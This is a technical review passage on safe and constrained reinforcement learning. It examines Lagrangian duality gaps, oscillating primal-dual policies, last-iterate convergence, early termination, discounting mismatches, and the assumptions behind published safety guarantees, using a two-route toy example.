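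Their experiment fits the theory. An agent on a grid must reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the program computed the best path exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap nearly vanished. With one policy-gradient step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging grid cells, which makes the policy coarser, widened the gap, and with the coarsest grid the agent could not learn to reach the goal. But a small gap only means that the optimal values of the problem and its dual are close. Each exact best path uses the same bridge on every trip, so none of them can take the unsafe bridge on 1% of trips, as an optimal policy would.

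### A good price with a bad policy

In the two-route example, a multiplier of 59 gives a dual value of 5.87, only 0.07 above the optimum, but the best response is always to take route A, which breaks the limit. A multiplier of 61 gives a dual value of 5.83, and the best response is always to take route B. A nearly optimal solution to the dual problem can therefore produce either policy.

An engineer who sets a fixed penalty by hand has the same problem. No penalty below or above 60 leads to p = 0.3. At exactly 60, every p gives L = 5.8, so every policy is a best response, and maximizing L does not distinguish the optimal policy from the others.

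*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this also happens in multi-step problems. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability in every state solves the problem. But if both regions have lower rewards than the base, the agent returns to the base as often as it can. If one region has a higher reward than the base and the other region, the agent stays there forever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is equally good.

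An unconstrained Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every optimal policy of the constrained problem randomizes, then at the optimal Lagrange multiplier at least one deterministic policy must match their penalized reward, and that policy either violates the constraint or earns less reward than the constrained optimum.

### How the policies alternate

Primal-dual methods adjust the policy and the price in turn. The usual rule for the price is

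λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. Suppose that η = 100, λ starts at 0.5, and the program finds the best policy for each price. Always taking A raises λ by 7 per round, and always taking B lowers it by 3. The first nine policies all take route A, until λ reaches 63.5. After that λ moves between 57.5 and 66.5, and every ten rounds contain three policies that always take A and seven that always take B. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 60, but the policies are still the same two.

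A network usually changes gradually instead of jumping to the best response, so the jumps become a cycle. With a single weight for the policy and very small gradient steps, p and λ circle the solution (0.3, 60) without getting closer to it. Lu and colleagues plotted such oscillations for a standard primal-dual method on a constrained problem with one decision and two actions.

Gradual learning can also prolong each violation. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' primal-dual run on the region-monitoring example, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. Meanwhile, the agent kept neglecting the region and the multiplier kept growing.

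### What a bound on average violation covers

The price rule leads directly to a guarantee for the average. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C(π) − d). Adding up N updates gives

average of (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ (λ_N − λ_0)/(ηN)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks as 1/N. In the example above, λ is 60.5 after 100 rounds, so the average excess is 0.006, and the averaged policy fails with probability 0.036. After 1,000 rounds, the average excess is 0.0006. The theorem about the averaged policy is correct, and its bound is tight.

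The excess is so small because positive and negative errors cancel. In every ten rounds, three policies exceed the limit by 0.07 and seven are below it by 0.03, so the excesses and the shortfalls each total 0.21. If a researcher counts only the excesses, they average 0.021 per round however long training continues, but a plot of the running average, where the errors cancel, would show steady convergence. Ding and colleagues also object that results about averages can conceal oscillation and overshoot in the individual policies.

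Averaging the networks' weights doesn't produce the averaged policy. Suppose again that p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), that the policies taking route A have θ = 20, and that those taking route B have θ = −5. Choosing a route A policy with probability 0.3 and a route B policy otherwise gives p ≈ 0.30. Averaging the weights in the same proportion gives θ = 2.5, so p ≈ 0.92 and the failure probability is 0.092. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe finding one set of parameters for the averaged policy as a difficult problem in its own right. Engineers normally deploy the last iterate instead, and the bound on the average gives no useful limit for it.

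### Making the last policy converge

Several newer methods make the policy respond smoothly to the price by adding a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The best response on the two routes is then no longer a fixed choice but

p = 1/(1 + e^−(6 − 0.10λ)/τ)

With τ = 1, p is 0.3 when λ is about 68.5. The update rule for λ with η = 100 now converges, because near the solution each update removes about a fifth of the remaining error. Each value of λ also has exactly one best policy, so the program can recover a policy to deploy once it has learned λ. Lu and colleagues end their algorithm with a recovery step of this kind.

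In most problems the bonus reduces the reward somewhat, so accuracy requires a small τ, which makes the policy more sensitive to errors. If λ is too low by 1, the probability of failure on the two routes is 0.032 with τ = 1 but 0.054 with τ = 0.1. The same trade-off appears in theorems by Ding and colleagues. They prove that the last policy of their regularized method is within ε of the best reward and of the limit after roughly on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates. Halving ε therefore takes about 64 times as many updates. Their error bound also divides the critic's error by τ, which has to shrink as ε².

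For log-linear policies, their guarantee therefore requires the squared error in fitting action values to be of order ε⁸, which is 10⁻⁸ for ε = 0.1 if the unstated constant is 1. Lu and colleagues relax the corresponding requirement to ε⁴, or 10⁻⁴. Their method also converges faster and doesn't need the assumption, common in earlier proofs, that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The value networks that Ilyas and colleagues measured were off by about 50%, so typical practice falls far short of even the weaker requirement.

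A second method from Ding and colleagues uses optimistic gradients. It takes a trial step, then computes the real step from the gradient there. It converges much faster and needs no entropy bonus. But the proof assumes that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that every state can be a starting state, and the rate depends on a problem-specific constant that may be very small.

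### Margins and damping

Under last-iterate theorems, the final policy can still exceed the limit by ε. Part of that excess can come from regularization, because both groups also penalize large multipliers. On the two routes with τ = 1, a penalty of 0.00005λ² shifts the solution to p ≈ 0.37, with a cost of about 0.037.

Tightening the constraints can remove the excess. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) requires each constraint to hold with a margin κ. If some policy meets the original constraints with φ to spare, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the margin lowers the best reward by at most κ/φ. This is because mixing a share κ/φ of that policy into the optimal one always creates the margin. In the two-route example, with κ = 0.003 and φ = 0.03, a tenth of the mixture comes from the policy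 that always chooses B. This gives p = 0.27 and lowers the reward by 0.18, to 5.62.

Bai and colleagues prove that their final policy then has zero expected violation. The expectation is over the randomness of training, so a single run may still end above the limit. Their algorithm averages visit counts over training and derives one policy from the average, which avoids the problem of averaging weights. But it needs a table of all states and actions and a simulator that can start from any of them. The formula for κ contains a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and they set it to 0.02 for their experiment, a queue with room for five customers. The constraint values, averaged over 200 runs, were strictly within their limits.

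A margin alone doesn't ensure that the last iterate meets the limit. If the limit on the two routes drops to 0.027, the exact best responses still alternate between always A and always B, and the policies that take A still fail with probability 0.10. The margin helps only if the policies converge. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a margin, the last policy from either of their methods eventually meets the original limit exactly.

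PID Lagrangian methods reduce the oscillation by changing how the Lagrange multiplier is set. The ordinary rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. A PID rule adds a term proportional to the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. When the policy moves gradually, the proportional term damps the oscillation by raising the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. It can't help if the policy jumps to a best response, since every multiplier other than 60 still leads to always choosing A or always choosing B.

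Ding and colleagues compared four methods on a small problem. An ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. The PID method barely oscillated, but its reward was far from optimal. Their regularized method met the constraint with slightly less than the best reward, and their optimistic method reached the highest reward of the four. This was a single experiment that used the same step size for every method, which may not have suited the PID method.

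### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policies alternate and build the alternation into the agent. Their method, state augmentation, makes the multiplier an extra input to the policy. During training, the agent learns the best response to every value of the multiplier. After deployment, the program keeps updating the multiplier based on how far the agent is above or below its constraint limits, so the multiplier records how much the agent has exceeded them.

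An agent with this design, choosing between the two routes, takes route A whenever λ is below 60. If the program updates λ after every trip, a failure raises it by 0.97η and any other trip lowers it by 0.03η. Once λ has reached 60, the agent typically takes route A for about ten trips until one fails, then takes route B for about 23. It therefore fails on about one trip in 33, or 3%, without randomizing.

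The theorem guarantees that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1, and that the expected average reward is within a multiple of η of the best. It assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that measurements of each policy's cost are unbiased. It also assumes the agent has learned an exact best response to every multiplier, which a network can only approximate. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met their targets.

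This guarantee suits a robot that must divide its time between regions, because the robot can make up for a shortfall later. It suits collisions less well, because a passenger on one of the ten trips along route A faces a failure probability of 0.10, and the 23 safer trips that follow do not lower that passenger's risk. If λ starts at zero, the agent also takes route A on every trip during an initial period. The program must be able to observe every failure, and the robot must survive it.

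### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The zero gap also depends on one fixed set of transition probabilities. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the designer knows only a range for them, and the policy must meet its constraint under the worst case in that range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap can then be positive.

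The example from Ma and colleagues has two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in the first state but must also spend enough discounted time in the second. From the first state it can stay or try to move, and an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Moving loses reward but helps meet the constraint, so the worst-case probability is 0.75 for the reward and 0.25 for the constraint. Their published gap assumes a required time of 1, but with γ = 0.5 no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a requirement of 1/9, their formulas give a best reward of 1.700 and a dual value of about 1.727, which leaves a small gap of about 0.027.

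The duality gap closes if the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide whether it will always try to move or never try. Its worst-case reward is then 1.727, and it meets the requirement exactly. In an ordinary CMDP, a single policy could match the visit counts of this mixture. Here it would have to match them under both success probabilities, which no policy that uses the same action probabilities throughout can do. The dual value therefore describes a mixture that the engineer can't replace with one such policy. Ma and colleagues note that another group has proved a zero gap for a different class of policies, and that a positive gap doesn't rule out the convergence of primal-dual methods.

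Their own method uses no multiplier. When the policy violates a constraint, the method updates the policy to reduce that violation, and it returns to improving reward once all constraints hold within a tolerance. It keeps the best policy found so far among those that meet the constraints within this tolerance, and the guarantee covers that one policy instead of an average. However, the tolerance grows with the range of possible transition probabilities, and the proof assumes accurate value estimates and a minimum probability of visiting every state under every policy. The method also selects the policy using estimated values, so the winner's curse applies as it does to any selected checkpoint.

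## What changes when loops, episodes and horizons are cut short?

Theorems about Lagrange multipliers describe the result of training after enough updates, but a real run stops after a fixed number. Within the run, the program also stops fitting the critic and solving for the next update before either has converged. It may end an episode at the first violation, and it counts cost over a limited number of steps, although most theorems are about discounted cost summed over an infinite future.

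### Inner loops that stop before they converge

The inner loops are short in the settings that Belouadah and colleagues used for CSPO and its competitors. A training run has 10 million steps, divided into 500 rounds of 20,000. Each round has ten update iterations, and CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO run the conjugate gradient solver for 10 or 15 iterations per solution. Achiam and colleagues report that in the original CPO experiments, the small network that predicts unsafe states got only 10 or 25 gradient steps per round.

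A proof that assumes exact cost advantages holds only if the critic catches up with each new policy before the next update. With so few steps, the critic may always lag. Suppose again that the agent can drive fast or slowly on route A, and that each update raises the route's failure probability by 0.02. If each round of fitting closes half the gap between the critic's prediction and the true value, the prediction settles at 0.02 below the true value. If each round closes only a tenth of the gap, the prediction is 0.12 too low after ten rounds. Proposition 2 has no term for this error, though the last-iterate bounds of Ding and colleagues include critic error.

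Stopping the conjugate gradient solver early is less dangerous. When CPO needs to reduce cost, it moves in the direction −x, where x approximates H⁻¹b. If the solver starts from zero, as it usually does, even an unfinished x satisfies bᵀx = xᵀHx, which is positive. The step therefore reduces the linearized cost, but less efficiently than the exact solution. For ordinary updates, CPO's line search still tests the resulting policy, so an inaccurate solution mostly lowers reward.

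The solver also works on a slightly different problem, because the settings include a damping coefficient of 0.1. Programs normally add this to each diagonal entry of H to keep the calculation stable. In the two-route example at p = 0.28, damping raises H from about 0.20 to 0.30 and shortens the longest permitted step from 0.31 to 0.26, which is an error in a safe direction.

The gap between theorem and program is wider for the multiplier. The convergence proof for CSPO assumes that each policy step is followed by one multiplier step, and that the policy steps shrink in proportion to ε⁴ to reach accuracy ε. The program instead runs a whole loop of policy steps for each multiplier step and keeps the learning rates fixed. Belouadah and colleagues separately prove that, within this inner loop, where the multiplier is held constant, the smallest squared gradient among T steps shrinks as 1/T,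 so halving the gradient takes four times as many steps. But the program keeps the last policy, which may not be the one with the smallest gradient, and a small gradient doesn't mean that the cost is within the limit.

A short run can also end before the multiplier is high enough. If an agent always takes route A, it exceeds the limit by 0.07. With CSPO's multiplier learning rate of 0.035, 500 rounds would raise the multiplier by only about 1.2, but it needs to reach 60, so the agent would take route A throughout training. An engineer could choose a larger rate, but a theorem about eventual convergence doesn't guarantee that any particular rate is large enough for 500 rounds.

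The multiplier also responds late because, at the end of each round, the program adjusts it using the cost of the policy that collected the data, not the policy it has just produced. If an update creates a violation, two successive policies act before the higher multiplier affects training. CSPO's extra corrective step responds one round sooner. Even so, violations on three locomotion tasks lasted between 2.3 and 7.5 rounds on average, depending on the task and on how sharply cost responded to changes in the weights. At 20,000 steps per round, that is about 47,000 to 149,000 steps.

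### Why stopping on KL divergence doesn't check cost

PPO-based methods reuse each batch for many gradient steps, so the policy can drift far from the one that collected the data. CSPO computes the KL divergence between the two policies after each step and ends the loop when it exceeds 0.02. Belouadah and colleagues list the same threshold for PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian version of PPO. They ran all the methods in OmniSafe, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning.

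This stopping rule measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has become safer. In the two-route example, a policy that starts at p = 0.3 reaches a KL divergence of 0.02 when p rises to 0.394 or falls to 0.211. The rule stops the updates at either value, although the lower one is safe and the higher one gives a failure probability of 0.039, almost a third above the limit. The rule can also stop a correction too early. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 and becomes safer reaches the threshold at about p = 0.40, where its failure probability is 0.04, still above the limit.

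Cost influences the direction of each step through the multiplier and CSPO's corrective term. But CPO's line search rejects a policy whose estimated cost is too high, and this loop has no such test. It doesn't strictly enforce the KL limit either. It checks the divergence after taking a step and stops if the threshold has been exceeded, but it keeps the policy that exceeded it. A theorem that assumes a KL divergence of at most 0.02 would not cover that policy.

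Adding a cost test would be simple because the program already calculates the surrogate cost, but the test would miss the same constraint violations that CPO's line search misses.

### Episodes that end at the first violation

Conservative safety critics and Recovery RL both end an episode at the first violation, so the undiscounted cost return is the probability of failure. This makes the limit easy to interpret but hides how bad a failure would be. Suppose two robots each enter a forbidden area in 3% of episodes, where one would leave after a single step and the other would stay for 100. If the episode ends on entry, both have a cost return of 0.03. If it continues, their cost returns are 0.03 and 3. Ending the episode on entry also prevents the second robot from learning how to leave, because its training data contains nothing that happens after entry.

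Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by terminating episodes early. They start with a CMDP that has a fixed number of steps H and a cost budget C, and add the running total of costs, b, to the state. Transitions and rewards stay the same while b is at most C. Once b exceeds C, the agent receives a termination reward r_e and enters a state it can't leave.

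They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy for this early-terminated problem is also the best policy for the CMDP. A policy that stays within the budget earns the same reward in both problems. Any other policy earns only its rewards up to the violation, plus r_e. If each step's reward is between 0 and r_max, any r_e below −H · r_max is low enough to make every violating policy worse than every safe one.

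The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the policy picks one fixed action in each state. Every episode from a given starting state then has the same cost, so a limit on expected cost also limits the cost of each episode. The proof also assumes that at least one policy stays within the budget.

The equivalence does not hold for the two routes, where failures are random. Always taking route A earns 10 + 0.10r_e on average and always taking route B earns 4, so A is better if the termination reward r_e is above −60 and B is better if it is below. No termination reward makes p = 0.3 the unique best choice, and any value below −60 produces an agent that always takes B and earns 4 instead of 5.8. Termination therefore acts like a fixed penalty, and −60 is the negative of the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

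The experiments depart from the theorem in similar ways. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10 in their mazes and −1 in the other tasks, because very low values can make agents too cautious. In their tests, lower values reduced both cost and reward, as a larger fixed penalty would. In the original Point-Gather task, the agent can collect two apples worth 10 each, so only a termination reward below −20 is certain to outweigh them. At −1, the agent can still gain reward overall by grabbing an apple and then hitting a bomb.

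For tasks that permit some cost, Sun and colleagues usually ended the episode at the first cost, as if the budget were zero. On a car navigation task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than tracking the remaining budget. Stopping early can also make a task impossible. In their counterexample, the agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and has a budget of 1, enough to cross it once. With a budget of zero, every crossing ends the episode, so the agent never learns what to do outside.

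Early termination saves training time because the agent doesn't explore states that it should avoid anyway. On three simulated walking tasks, agents learned to walk when a fall ended the episode and failed to learn when it didn't. But the agent also sees fewer states, so Sun and colleagues gave it a memory of recent steps to help it generalize. The resulting agent solved an easy maze in all ten runs and a hard one in eight, while CPO solved the easy maze in four runs and never solved the hard one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early termination, since the two agents also used different learning algorithms and only one had a memory.

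Termination can also distort reported costs. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO, which stop an episode when its cost exceeds a set range. Ji, Zhou and colleagues note that some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00 for this reason. This is the cost when the episode stopped, and the same policy could accumulate a much higher cost in a full episode. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, averaged 374 on one of the car tasks, but under the same stopping rule its reported cost would also have been about 25.

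### Discounted limits and limits per episode

Proposition 2 bounds the discounted cost over an infinite future. The theory behind CSPO uses the same kind of cost, with γ = 0.99, but the experiments limit the average undiscounted cost per episode to 25. If the cost is a constant c per step, the discounted sum is c/(1 − γ) = 100c, and the total for a 1,000-step episode is 1,000c. This ratio suggests a discounted limit of 2.5, one tenth of the episode limit. The conversion works only if costs are spread evenly over the episode.

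A cost of 1 at step 10 has a discounted value of 0.90, while the same cost at step 900 has a value of 0.0001. The table shows the result for 1,000-step episodes:

| When costs occur | Cost per episode | Discounted cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 in every step | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1 in each of the first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| 1 in each of the last 25 steps | 25 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in every step after the first 368 | 632 | 2.5 |

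No other fixed conversion solves the problem. The discounted limit would have to be at least 22.2 for every policy that costs at most 25 per episode to meet it. But a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every step after the first 150, or 850 in total, would also meet that limit. Ruling out every policy that costs more than 25 would require a limit of about 0.0012, which also rules out a policy whose only cost is a single violation in the first 660 steps.

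The mismatch is small when episodes are short compared with 1/(1 − γ), which was 200 steps in the 2017 CPO experiments. Discounting reduces the weight of the last step by only 7% in Point-Gather, which lasts 15 steps, but by more than 99% in the humanoid task, which lasts 1,000. The point mass's Circle task has a different problem, because its recordings stop after 50 to 65 steps. If the robot would otherwise keep running, those steps account for only 22% to 28% of the total weight in the infinite discounted sum, and the rest has to come from a critic's predictions or is left out.

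Combining an episode total with a discounted cost in one formula can also make an update look safer than it is. CSPO's surrogate constraint adds the current cost return to 100 times an average discounted cost advantage. Suppose a program uses an episode total of 20 as the cost return, and the limit is 25. The second term can then be as large as 5, which allows an average advantage of 0.05. If the added cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the cost per step can rise by 0.05, which raises the episode total by 50, to 70. The KL divergence limit would often stop the update earlier, and the excess would show up in the next batch.

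In practice, agents are less likely to ignore late costs than the table suggests. CSPO's surrogate weights all recorded steps equally, so the program still penalizes an action at step 900 that causes an immediate violation. But at γ = 0.99, a cost that occurs 300 steps after the action that caused it has only 5% of its full weight, and the risk discounts in Recovery RL shrink delayed costs even faster.

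Raising γ brings the discounted cost closer to the episode total but weakens the theorem. With a KL limit of 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the factor that multiplies ε_C in Proposition 2 from about 1,400 to about 141,000. Even at γ = 0.999, a cost at the last step of a 1,000-step episode gets only 37% of its full weight. The exact Lyapunov theorem of Chow and colleagues avoids this mismatch between discounted and total cost because it limits the undiscounted cost per episode.

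## Which proofs count the approximation errors, and what do they cost?

Some results account for approximation errors from the start. Two convergence proofs for neural networks include a term for the network's error. Log-barrier methods keep each policy far enough inside the limit to absorb sampling error, and some model-based methods plan for the most dangerous environment that fits the data. An engineer can also test the finished policy on new episodes, regardless of how it was trained. These are the best replies to the charge that deep methods lose their guarantees, but each requires more data, requires prior knowledge or reduces reward.

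### A natural-gradient bound with a term for the network

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends their 2020 result. Their method, NPG-PD, updates the policy with the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the matrix H that CPO also uses. It adjusts the Lagrange multiplier by the usual primal-dual rule.

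The program calculates the natural gradient by regression, fitting the advantages with a weighted sum of the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities. Using a finite number of samples causes an estimation error, ε_est, which shrinks as the program collects more. The transfer error, ε_bias, is the mean squared error of the best fit to the current policy's data, measured on the optimal policy's states and actions. For example, if the current policy rarely takes route A, the fit may match the data well but misjudge the risk of driving fast there.

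For smooth policies, the bound on the average excess cost after T updates is

C/((1 − γ)⁴√T) + (2 + ξ)/(1 − γ) · (√ε_bias + √(κ · ε_est/(1 − γ)))

Here ξ is the margin by which some policy meets the constraint, κ measures how well the starting distribution covers the optimal policy's behaviour, and C depends on ξ and on the smoothness of the policy.

More updates shrink the first term and more samples shrink the last, but neither reduces the transfer error. With γ = 0.99, its factor is at least 200, so a typical error of 0.5 in the advantages is enough to raise the bound to 100, the highest possible return for a cost of 0 or 1 per step. The version of the theorem for sampled gradients has another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so there an error of 0.005 is enough. Bringing the first term down to 1 takes at least 8 × 10¹⁶ updates, because C is never below 2.8.

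If the transfer error is zero, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ sampled trajectories to reach accuracy ε, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. The 2020 version needed on the order of 1/ε⁶. Both results apply to the average over all iterates, not to the policy an engineer would deploy.

The sampled version also assumes that H stays clearly invertible for every setting of the weights. Ding and colleagues cite work showing that some neural policies satisfy this. An ordinary network with a hidden layer violates the assumption when all its weights are zero, because changing a first-layer weight then has no effect on the output. Their algorithm, as printed, starts with all weights at zero. A random start avoids that point, but the assumption still fails because it covers every setting of the weights.

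The NPG-PD paper tested its method on six simulated robots with speed limits, the largest a humanoid, using three random seeds. On the ant and the humanoid, NPG-PD earned more reward than four other methods at similar speeds. The paper says both errors can be small in practice, but its experiments report only reward and speed, so readers can't use them to work out how large the bound would be.

### CRPO and very wide networks

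*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) does not use a multiplier. Like the later method of Ma and colleagues, it increases reward when every estimated cost is at most d plus a tolerance, and reduces cost otherwise. At the end, it picks one policy at random from those that passed this check.

This output is safer than a random draw from all iterates, which in the two-route example could be a policy that always takes route A. CRPO excludes such policies if the tolerance is small and the cost estimates are accurate. If the estimates are off by at most e, every policy in the remaining set has a cost of at most d plus the tolerance plus e. The last iterate may not be in that set, so an engineer who deploys it without checking can't rely on this bound.

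The theorem for networks covers a network with one hidden layer of m units. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, its bound on the excess cost is

1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 · m^(1/8))

The network must be 256 times as wide to halve the second term. With γ = 0.99 and a width of m = 128, the term is about 55,000 if the unstated constant is 1, although no policy can have a cost return above 100. The term falls to 100 only when m reaches 10²⁴. The tolerance in the theorem also contains a term proportional to m/√T, so a wider network needs more updates. The stated bound omits the factor m from that term, even though any cost within the tolerance passes the check.

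The proof fixes the output weights and keeps the other weights within a set distance of their random starting values. It also assumes that every policy's true value functions belong to a class that infinitely wide networks can represent. However, training can start from an unsafe policy.

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum. Averaged over ten seeds, CRPO's costs followed their limits almost exactly, while a tuned primal-dual method tended to enforce the constraints too strictly or too loosely. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, the updates used TRPO, and the tolerance was fixed at 0.5. The experiments therefore support the switching rule but don't satisfy the theorem's premises.

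### Log barriers

Neither of these results guarantees that every policy during training is safe. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a safety guarantee for each policy during training, which holds with high probability, in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023; conference version 2025). They use LB-SGD, which Usmanova, As and colleagues developed in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for problems where the program has only noisy measurements of how close it is to a violation.

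The algorithm adds a logarithm of the remaining budget to the reward:

B(π) = J(π) + η · log(d − J_C(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the policy that maximizes B keeps its cost below the limit. In the two-route example, setting the derivative to zero gives a remaining budget of η/60. With η = 0.3 that is 0.005, so the agent takes route A with probability 0.25 and earns a reward of 5.5 instead of 5.8. The lost reward is exactly η in this example, and at most η per constraint in any CMDP solved as a linear program.

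The gradient of B weights cost by η/(d − J_C). With η = 0.3, this weight is 15 at p = 0.1, 60 at p = 0.25 and 300 at p = 0.29. The barrier raises the weight before violations occur, while a Lagrangian method raises its weight only afterwards.

Even with the barrier, a long step can jump over the limit, so the step size has to depend on the remaining budget and on how fast the cost can change. If one weight θ determines p through the sigmoid function, the cost on the two routes changes by at most 0.025 per unit of θ. With 0.005 of the budget left, any step shorter than 0.2 is safe. For a general policy, Ni and Kamgarpour bound the rate of change by M_g/(1 − γ)², where M_g is the largest gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. If M_g = 1, γ = 0.99 and the remaining budget is 1, this bound guarantees safety only for steps shorter than 0.0001.

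The program must also measure the remaining budget accurately. Ni and Kamgarpour average the total costs of sampled episodes, without a learned critic, and bound the error from ending those episodes after H steps. At γ = 0.99, about 690 steps keep that error below 0.1. Their sampling bound requires about 295,000 episodes to estimate the return to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. One estimate would therefore take about 200 million steps, 20 times as many as a full training run in the CSPO experiments.

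The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples in total, ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with 1/ε⁴ for a similar method that guarantees zero violation only on average. If the unstated constants were equal, guaranteeing safety at every update would take 100 times as many samples at ε = 0.1. They also list a method that needs 1/ε¹⁴ samples and guarantees safety only for the last policy.

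In Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem, the transfer error, which reflects the network's limitations, reduces the final reward. Unlike in the guarantee for NPG-PD, it doesn't enter the safety claim. A poor network may learn little, but it stays safe if the sampling rules and the bounds on its gradients hold.

Training has to start from a policy with some budget left. An untrained agent that chooses between the routes with equal probability has a cost of 0.05, and the logarithm of its remaining budget, 0.03 − 0.05, is undefined. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) attributes LB-SGD's guarantee to the combination of the barrier, a safe start, assumptions about the measurements, and the prescribed step-size and sampling rules. If a programmer keeps the barrier but uses a standard optimizer with a fixed learning rate and small batches, the proof no longer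 applies.

Usmanova and colleagues report that their approach was effective at minimizing constraint violation in reinforcement learning tasks. This is weaker than the theorem, which guarantees that, with high probability, no violations occur.

### Calibrated models of the environment

A log-barrier method learns about cost only from policies it has already run, whereas a model-based method can predict a policy's cost before running it. Kushwaha and Biron consider it intuitive that model-based methods should have stronger guarantees. ActSafe, by Yarden As and others (2025), learns a model of the environment that also estimates its own uncertainty. It explores where the model is uncertain, but only with policies whose cost is acceptable under pessimistic predictions. Its theorem guarantees safety throughout learning and a nearly optimal policy in finite time, under regularity assumptions on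 the dynamics and constraints. The 2026 result of Vignola and colleagues, which uses a set of sampled models, belongs to the same family.

These proofs need a calibrated model. If μ(s, a) is the predicted outcome and σ(s, a) its uncertainty, the true outcome f(s, a) must satisfy

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a)

for every state and action at once, with high probability. This is much stricter than being right in 95% of states. If each of 100 states independently had a 95% chance of satisfying the inequality, all of them would do so only 0.6% of the time.

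For Gaussian processes, a theorem gives a valid β if the programmer knows a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be, but no comparable theorem covers an ordinary ensemble of networks. Suppose five networks estimate route A's failure probability as 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.09. Their mean is 0.08 and their standard deviation is about 0.006, so with β = 2 the pessimistic estimate is about 0.093. That permits p = 0.32, which makes the true failure probability 0.032. The estimate would reach the true value of 0.10 only if β were about 3.2, and the programmer can't find that number from the networks' disagreement alone. Checking predictions against new data helps, but only for states like those in the data.

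Even with a valid model, safe exploration can be slow. Suppose route B is known to be safe and nothing is known about route A. If the agent takes A with probability 0.03, it meets the limit even if A always fails, but it needs about 3,300 trips to take A 100 times. If 10 of those 100 trips fail, a 95% upper bound on A's failure probability is 0.164, and the agent may raise its probability of taking A to 0.18. It then earns 5.1, which is 0.7 below the optimum. After 10,000 trips on A with 1,000 failures, the gap would be less than 0.1.

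ActSafe's practical version uses neural networks to control simulated robots from camera images. No one can verify calibration on tasks anywhere near that large, so the guarantee there depends on the unproven assumption that the networks are calibrated.

### Testing the finished policy

A test on new data needs no assumption about the network or how it learned. In 2019, Philip Thomas and others built such a test into what they called Seldonian algorithms. The designer specifies the behaviour to avoid and the highest acceptable probability of returning a solution that shows it. The algorithm finds a candidate solution with one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution. Never returning a solution would also satisfy the guarantee, so the algorithm's usefulness depends on how often good candidates pass. One demonstration adjusted insulin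 doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

For an agent on the two routes, the simplest test is to freeze the policy and run it for 100 new episodes. A policy with failure probability q gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − q)^100. This equals 0.05 when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

With zero failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0295, just under the limit of 0.03. A policy whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

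The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. A common approximation calculates the upper bound from the sample's standard deviation. With no failures the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound would be zero after any number of episodes.

The test also rejects many safe policies. The best policy for the two routes, with a failure probability of exactly 0.03, passes less than 5% of the time. One with a failure probability of 0.01 passes only 37% of the time. An engineer who wants a good chance of passing has to train a more cautious policy or run a longer test that permits some failures:

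| Test episodes | Failures allowed | Failure probability that passes 90% of the time | Expected reward on the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.015 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 271 | 0.025 | 5.5 |

If a policy fails and the engineer trains and tests another, the selection effect returns unless the test is stricter. If the 5% chance of a false pass is divided equally over ten attempts, each policy needs at least 174 new episodes without a failure to pass, compared with 99 for a single attempt.

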